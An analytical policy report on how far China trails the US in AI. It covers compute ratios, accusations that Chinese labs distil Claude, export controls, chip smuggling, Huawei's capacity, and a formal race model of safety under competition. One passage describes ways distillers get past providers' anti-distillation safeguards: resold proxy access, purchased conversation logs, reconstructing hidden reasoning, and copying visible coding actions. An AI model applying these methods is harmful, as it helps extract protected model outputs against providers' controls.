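Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At fivefold annual growth, a developer with 16 times as much compute has an expected lead of about 21 months (ln 16 ÷ ln 5 = 1.72 years). If algorithmic progress is included, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the expected lead is about 12 months.

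The right figure depends on how good Chinese developers' algorithms are. If they match the Americans' today, only a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, and the lag is 12 months. If their algorithms are as far behind as their models, the equation becomes 15^L = 16 × 3^L, where L is the lag in years. This simplifies to 5^L = 16, which gives a lag of 21 months. Keeping up in algorithms therefore shortens the lag by about eight months.

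Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about five months less than you would expect from China's computing power, assuming its algorithms were as good as those in the US.

This calculation assumes that the ratio has been steady, that both sides put the same share of their compute into their best models, and that capability depends only on effective compute. The second assumption is doubtful. The ratio of 16 covers all the computing power the laboratories can use, not just what they use for training, and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American companies have more paying customers and probably use a larger share of their chips to serve them, so the ratio for training could be lower.

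| American compute ÷ Chinese compute | What it compares | Expected lead if g = 5 | Expected lead if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the two countries, AI Futures Project | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7 | chips delivered to each country since 2022 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 | leading laboratories | 21 months | 12 months |

If the United States has five times China's computing power and their algorithms are equally good, China's small lag needs no further explanation. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects a gap of three to six months despite a fivefold American lead. It points out that both countries' chips are divided among many companies and uses. Comparing laboratories' computing power is a better guide to frontier models than comparing countries', but the share a laboratory uses for training matters as much as its total.

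### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also starts from a ratio of 16. According to ChinaTalk, IFP uses the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate that the United States should be about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

A lead of 13 months corresponds to g = 13 in the formula above, which is close to the case where both countries have equally good algorithms. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows from the same formula, where halving the lead has the same effect as cutting the ratio from 16 to 4, because ln(4) is half of ln(16).

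The 13-month estimate is uncertain even if the ratio is right. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that range implies an expected lead of 10 to 15 months.

The 6.5-month estimate for distillation is less certain. IFP calibrated it partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk calls the available evidence scarce. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. IFP's result also closely matches the observed gap, but this is weak support because that gap was public before IFP made its estimate.

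### What distillation can do

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, records the answers, and trains a "student" model to imitate them. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn that too. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the technique in 2015. It has many ordinary uses. For example, Black Forest Labs distilled its own image generator into smaller versions (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over "adversarial" distillation, where a company copies a competitor's model without permission.

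Distillation saves compute because the alternative, reinforcement learning, wastes much of it on failed attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If it succeeds once in 100 tries, it needs about 100 attempts to produce one good solution, while a teacher model that succeeds half the time needs about two. The Hindustan Times article reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so imitators can save more compute than before.

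DeepSeek's paper on R1 compared the two methods by training one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. On a competition mathematics exam, the first scored 47% and the second 72.6%. But the Qwen model was much smaller than R1, and DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all its reasoning. A Chinese frontier model is much closer in ability to Claude, so it should gain less from training on Claude's answers.

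Distillation also doesn't remove the need for chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of American AI companies, explains that the student model's ability depends on how many outputs its developer can get and how much compute the developer has to train it.

The benefits of distillation are also "very jagged", according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* They can be massive for a skill that a laboratory hasn't yet built its own training for, but most distillation is fairly harmless work such as cleaning up existing data. This unevenness could help explain why China is closest in agentic coding, which several of the reported campaigns targeted.

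### The accusations against Chinese companies

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which counts "exchanges" with Claude that it attributes to Chinese companies.

| Anthropic's report, 2026 | Company | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million in about six weeks |
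| September | Alibaba | over 151 million in three months |
| September | five companies together | over 180 million in five months |

The September figures may include some of June's, so adding the rows together could double-count. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the number of fraudulent accounts in the February and June reports at roughly 49,000. It also repeats Anthropic's claim that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

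The US government has made similar accusations. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data it had illicitly obtained from American laboratories and on banned chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

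SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. Anthropic also competes with these companies and wants stricter rules against them. Some Chinese models resemble American ones and identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence, because a model can pick up such phrases from chatbot answers posted on the web.

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. DeepSeek has said that R1 didn't learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its web data may have contained some AI-written text. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that Washington is treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies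 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

Some of the evidence for distillation comes from China, so a blanket denial would be hard to believe. According to *The Imitation Trap*, from the newsletter AI Under Heaven, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The ban suggests that some developers were doing so. A former ByteDance researcher told the newsletter that some laboratories distil from Claude "just to be fast", because they lack chips and good data.

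Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* also attributes distillation to a lack of data, and argues that only independent start-ups really need to distil because the technology giants have plenty of their own data. Anthropic hadn't accused any of the giants then, but its later figures for Alibaba are by far the largest of all, which makes the argument much weaker.

The size of a campaign doesn't show how much the company gained from it. DeepSeek has one of China's best laboratories, but Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it, about a thousandth of Alibaba's later total. DeepSeek either got its data elsewhere or didn't need much.

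### Can American companies stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation during 2026. Both now hide their models' full reasoning, flag suspicious patterns of requests, and check reasoning that customers send back. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude identifies as distillation and refuses.

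Anthropic says the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. These are the company's own early figures, and even if they're right, the benefit to Chinese companies may fall by much less. A 99% cut to 180 million exchanges would still leave 1.8 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's answers. Matching a frontier model takes far more data, but a well-chosen remainder could still be useful.

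Chinese developers also have ways around the defences. "Transfer stations" in China resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data, so a laboratory can buy Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically.

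Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. Claude has to tell a programmer's computer which files to edit and which tests to run, so its actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese developer can check whether the resulting code works and train its own model on the successful examples.

The new defences should eventually provide a test of IFP's estimate. If distillation halves the gap and the defences work, new Chinese models should fall towards a year behind as their developers run out of fresh American data. DeepSeek is reportedly already struggling with hidden reasoning. However, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips abroad at about the same time, so either change could explain a wider gap.

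### Ideas that someone else has already tested

A follower can save a lot of compute without copying any outputs. Suppose a leading laboratory tests ten research ideas, using one unit of compute on each, and one works. It then uses five units to train a model with that idea, for a total of 15. A follower that knows which idea worked can repeat that one experiment and train the same model with six units. Using 2.5 times less compute is equivalent to about four months by the formula above with g = 15. The numbers are invented, but they show that knowing which ideas work could by itself explain most of the five months that computing power doesn't explain.

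Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes several ways such knowledge can spread, including gossip, researchers changing jobs, and outsiders reconstructing a method from public information. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once someone had shown it could be done.

Reasoning models are a good example of a Chinese developer following an American one. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and showed that more reinforcement learning improved it, but didn't explain the training method. DeepSeek, with a reported 100 to 150 engineers, released R1 four months later. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* calls R1 impressive but rejects the conclusion that China had caught up. *DeepSeek Don't Panic* describes following as "fundamentally vastly easier" than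 leading.

Training materials also get cheaper with time. Frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can mark. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers a few months later for much less.

Chinese developers also borrow from one another. Moonshot closely modeled the design of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3, whose methods and weights DeepSeek had published. But American companies can read the same papers, so publishing does more to spread progress within China than to narrow the gap with the United States.

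### Sparse models and DeepSeek's $6 million

Many Chinese models use a sparse "mixture of experts", which divides much of the network into small parts and activates only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It therefore needs about an eighteenth of the computation per token that an ordinary model of the same total size would. An ordinary model that big would probably perform better, but not by nearly enough to justify the extra computation.

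DeepSeek's technical report says training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million, the source of the widely quoted "$6 million" figure.

The reported chip-hours are believable. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). To do that in the reported time, the H800s would need to run at about a third of their rated 16-bit speed, which is a normal rate for training.

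DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The run used 2,048 H800 chips for about eight weeks. AI CERTs, a professional training company, gives an estimate of 60,000 advanced chips for DeepSeek's whole stock, about 30 times as many. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make R1, the model that alarmed investors, and later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000.

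V3's training cost was also closer to the existing trend than many people thought. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3's cost was roughly in line with the normal decline in costs for a model released months later. Amodei runs a competitor, but the threefold yearly gain from algorithms supports his claim.

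### Is it talent rather than copying?

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation, or training a model on data from another model, gives Chinese models a useful head start in reasoning when the data comes from American models, but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. Anthropic, by contrast, contends that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting loopholes in export controls.

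The timing of China's catch-up is evidence against distillation as the main explanation. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the American lead on the ECI shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, a year before the campaigns that Anthropic has described. Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier undetected, but OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start, so R1's developers couldn't simply have copied it.

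Chinese engineers have also focused on making models efficient. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan linked this focus partly to China's shortage of chips and capital.

However, talent alone can't easily explain why the gap is so small. China would need algorithms about four times as efficient as America's to cut a 12-month gap to six or seven months. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better algorithms faster, since their rivals can run more experiments. American companies also employ many excellent researchers, including Chinese ones, and can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes.

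Talent and engineering are probably the main reason China isn't nearly two years behind, because they let its developers keep up in algorithms. Distillation probably saves them a few more months. An estimate of 6.5 months is towards the high end, since it assumes that proven ideas, cheaper data and a compute ratio below 16 contribute nothing.

Some Chinese developers worry about the limits of following other labs. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang told ByteDance's AI staff that distillation only replicates what Claude can already do, so a developer that relies on it can keep closing the gap but will struggle to take the lead.

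## Do export controls preserve the American lead?

Export controls probably preserve part of the American lead, perhaps five months of it by a rough calculation. But the controls have had large gaps. Smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent abroad many of the chips they couldn't legally buy.

### How a chip control works

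Export controls usually require a company to get a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before selling a listed product to a listed destination. BIS can approve the sale, limit it or refuse. Foreign companies need licences too if they rely on American technology. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American machines, so it can't make advanced AI chips for Huawei without American permission.

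BIS defines the controlled chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Since late 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips also need one if they have high performance per square millimetre, because otherwise a company could sell several small chips in place of one big one.

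The controls also cover what China would need to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its 2022 and 2023 rules aim to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. The United States has also controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, since December 2024. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's EUV machines to China since 2019. Since 2023 it has also required licences for the company's more advanced immersion machines, which are a generation older than EUV.

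### From October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines going to China |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the chip limits and adds countries |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | BIS orders stricter checks by chip factories and publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
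| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States allows H20 sales again, and China then restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump's administration announces that it will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 |
| January 2026 | The United States approves H200 sales, and Beijing tells its AI companies to hold off |
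| November 2026 | BIS restricts rented computing abroad and withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule |

The first chip limits, set in 2022, were easy to get around because they covered only chips that were both fast and had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which had slower connections, until BIS closed that gap in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the model's success in December 2024 is stronger evidence that the 2022 rule was weak than that the later rules are.

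Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, well under the export limit. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, while the H100s in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. By this measure, the controls tripled the price of legal computing power for Chinese buyers. However, the H20 has good memory, so it's better value for answering users' queries than its rated speed implies.

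The United States has at times loosened its export controls. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 was the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for China. Its processor is as fast as an H100's, and it has more memory. But Beijing told buyers to hold off, so in early 2026 the Chinese government was doing more than the American one to keep H200s out of China.

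### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. It estimated the total in two separate ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

One estimate, which adds up allegations from indictments and press investigations, is that about 282,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data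 centres. The remaining 50,000 may not all be in China, and it is possible that none are missing.

Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations, for chips that never arrived and for smuggling that nobody detected. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If 150,000 of the alleged chips arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled is 600,000. At a detection rate of 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is less than 190,000. The detection rate is the most important number in this half of the estimate. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

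To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The rough agreement is encouraging, although some of the same chips appear in the evidence for both. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk are somewhat lower, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's.

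Epoch AI estimates that China bought legally or made itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of computing power. Smuggled computing power would therefore be about 35% of China's total at the median estimate, with a full range from about a fifth to well over half.

### The missing servers from Malaysia

Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Chip smuggling would explain the gap, because smugglers have to hide the shipments in Malaysia but not in China, where selling the chips is legal.

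The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, or perhaps half that at black-market prices. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, since importers often record where goods were made, while exporters record where the goods are going. Servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear in one country's figures but not the other's.

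Enforcement seems to have worked in this case, at least for a while. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Smugglers may have switched to other countries. Data on Chinese server imports from Thailand, Indonesia and elsewhere over the same months would show how much of the trade moved rather than stopped.

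C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the diversion of chips, because they cover only six months of government trade records and only the chips those records name.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies probably got access to even more chips by renting them abroad than by smuggling them. A company could send its data to a foreign data centre, train a model there and bring home the trained parameters without moving any chips. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold by Fortune (2025). 80,000 Hours adds that the four engineers each carried 15 hard drives in a suitcase and that about 300 servers were rented. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips.

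Larger companies had longer-lasting arrangements. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. The total amount rented is very uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power in all. That is about 900,000 more than Epoch AI's figures imply for chips inside China, but an error in either estimate could easily be bigger than the difference.

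The rule of 19 November 2026 is the first American control aimed directly at this trade. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to the combined access of all such companies at a data centre. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, less than a third of what the four engineers apparently rented.

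Running at 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. A Chinese company might also rent that many from each of several unconnected data centres to help it run experiments and serve users. But if the data centres shared one workload, BIS would count them as one. The rule therefore restricts very large training runs much more than research.

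Systems that only recommend products or content are also exempt, which should matter to ByteDance. Chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed one, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, predicts that the rule will help protect America's lead, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

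The rule may not survive in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill that would grant the agency authority over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose the whole rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

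The rule had also had little effect by December. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some of the change came earlier, when Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July 2026 and told data-centre operators to get most of their business from outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*.

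### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Huawei can't replace the American chips that China is losing, at least not in this decade. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's output will equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's range, it would produce only 6% as much.

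Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory probably comes from:

| Memory | Huawei chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM during 2026. With only Chinese HBM after that, Huawei's computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced for it in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

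The other limit is manufacturing. Huawei's main chipmaker, the Shanghai company SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it has to expose each layer of a chip several times with older ones. This is slower and more expensive, and SMIC's transistors are still only half as dense as those in TSMC's 3-nanometre chips.

Manufacturing defects also reduce Huawei's supply of usable chips. If defects occur at random, averaging D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A cm² that work is about e^(−D × A). Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 cm² each, and its successor uses two of about 4 cm². At a hypothetical but plausible rate of 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14% of the larger pieces would work and 30% of the smaller ones, which is probably why Huawei shrank them. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates that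 5% to 20% of Huawei's chips were usable, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's past output also makes its factories look more capable than they are. When engineers took apart its leading 2025 chip, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chip factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless its designer has approval, which should make it harder for Huawei to order chips through front companies.

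### How much of the lead comes from controls?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which supports tight controls, calculated how much more AI computing power the United States would gain than China in 2026 under different policies. It assumed that American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Chinese companies 167,000, and that the United States would get three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China (6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000).

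The last column applies the formula for expected lead from the previous section, with effective compute growing fifteenfold a year.

| IFP scenario for 2026 | American ÷ Chinese gains in compute | Expected American lead |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 15 months |
| No exports, smugglers take 4% | 11.7 | 11 months |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 4.0 | 6 months |
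| All American chipmakers sell freely | 0.9 | none |

Chinese production is so small that smuggling only 4% of America's chips cuts the ratio by more than half. The 26% in the third row matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a market without chip controls. The American lead is about five months longer in the row above it.

Five months is a rough figure. The scenarios leave out rented chips, and counting them would shrink the benefit of the controls. Every row also keeps the limits on chipmaking machines, so the comparison would miss some of the benefit. The scenarios compare only one year's new chips, while developers use chips from several years. The third row assumes that China would buy the B30A, a cut-down B300 that Nvidia was developing for the Chinese market.

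In the formula, a constant ratio of computing power gives a constant lag, so export controls that only stopped China from catching up would produce a stable gap. The gap stayed at about seven months from 2023 to 2025 while the rules tightened, but this doesn't show that the controls have failed, though people sometimes argue that it does.

Some direct evidence suggests that chips hold Chinese developers back. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company used Huawei chips for training, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. But American developers also release models late, so one delay is weak evidence.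 Planned and actual release dates for many models in both countries, with the reasons for each delay, would be better evidence.

### Do controls help Huawei?

The best-known argument against controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Jensen Huang was the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls until he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. He wanted to sell China more chips to keep its developers on American technology, which was also in Nvidia's interest.

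Huawei has gained customers, partly because of Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia. It expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 as sales of Nvidia's H200 stalled, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

IFP responds that Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has, so losing some of them wouldn't reduce its output. This is convincing for the next few years but less so in the long run, because higher revenue and a guaranteed market help Huawei pay for research. Shortages also encourage workarounds. In October 2025 IFP calculated that China's own HBM would support only about 275,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. But Huawei designed another chip around slower memory and planned to ship 750,000 of those.

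The argument would look stronger if Huawei could no longer sell all its chips, because Nvidia's absence would then be supporting its sales. Beijing may already believe something like this, since it keeps Nvidia's chips out to protect its own industry. However, IFP suspected that Beijing's 2025 restrictions were partly a way to bargain for better chips.

### Lost sales and retaliation

Export controls cost American companies less when chips are scarce, because a processor that Nvidia can't sell to China goes to someone else, usually an American customer. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 for inventory and orders it could no longer use. If demand for AI chips fell and Nvidia had some left over, the lost Chinese sales would matter much more.

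Retaliation is a more serious drawback. China dominates several of the minerals that chips and electronics depend on. Akimitsu puts the concentration index at about 9,800 for gallium production and 8,100 for rare-earth processing, equivalent to one country holding 99% and 90% of those markets. He argues that losing these materials is a bigger danger than paying more for them, because they make up so little of a product's cost.

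China has used this leverage before. SemiAnalysis describes the rare-earth cut-off of 2025 as partly a reaction to American chip policy. It also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called renewed Nvidia sales a condition for restarting the shipments. If he was right, Washington loosened a chip control in exchange for minerals. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs at the time, so chip policy was probably only part of the reason for the cut-off.

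After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027. If China imposed new mineral restrictions and cited the chip rule as the reason, that would be good evidence that the controls provoke retaliation.

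Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of interfering with normal trade (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China also interferes with this trade by telling its companies not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

Controls may also make the two governments more hostile to each other. The United States published the rule days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and shortly before the two countries' first scheduled talks on AI safety. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests the dispute could affect those talks. The countries were already rivals before 2022, so it's hard to say how much hostility the controls add. If a safety agreement were cancelled or weakened and officials blamed the chip controls, that would be stronger evidence than angry statements.

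### Isolating the effect

The IFP scenarios and the 13-month estimate in the previous section are both based on the assumption that more computing power produces better models, so neither can be used to test whether the controls widened the gap. A proper test would compare China with a similar country that faced no controls, but no such country exists. The H20 restriction of 2025 might have served as an experiment, but it lasted only about three months, and smuggling rose during that time.

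The deadline of 17 February 2027 offers a better test of whether rented chips matter. Chinese developers differ in how many chips they rent abroad. If those chips matter, the companies that relied on them most should fall further behind than those with their own data centres. Tom's Hardware suggests that both the rule and the crackdown on distillation may widen the gap between the United States and China. Comparing companies would help to separate the two effects, which can't be done from the gap alone.

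The comparison would need fairly good data on who rents what, which Chinese companies don't publish. Licence applications would give BIS some of it.

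## Does competition lead developers to accept more risk?

Competition probably leads developers to accept more risk. Most of the pressure on the leading American companies comes from one another, because their nearest rivals are American. People often argue that the American lead over China is good for safety because a country that is ahead has time to be careful. Formal models of technology races support part of that argument, though in some of them a bigger lead makes disaster more likely. In practice, developers have made their safety promises depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic has also held back new models.

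### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

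A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e is the "enmity" between teams, or how much they dislike losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The paper gives the leader's safety level as D/e without showing the steps, but they are short. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level just below s − D. The second team therefore compares two payoffs:

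- overtaking is worth almost s − D
- letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e)

These are equal when s − D = s − se, which gives s = D/e. If the leader's safety level were above D/e, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. So D/e, capped at 1, is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team that incentive.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
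|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 improves the leader's safety here as much as extending the lead from 0.2 to 0.5. This matters for export controls, which may lengthen the American lead but also make the two governments more hostile. If controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

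D can't be converted into months. At a lead of 1, the second team could drop every precaution and still only draw level with a completely safe leader, and nobody knows how many months of AI development that lead would represent.

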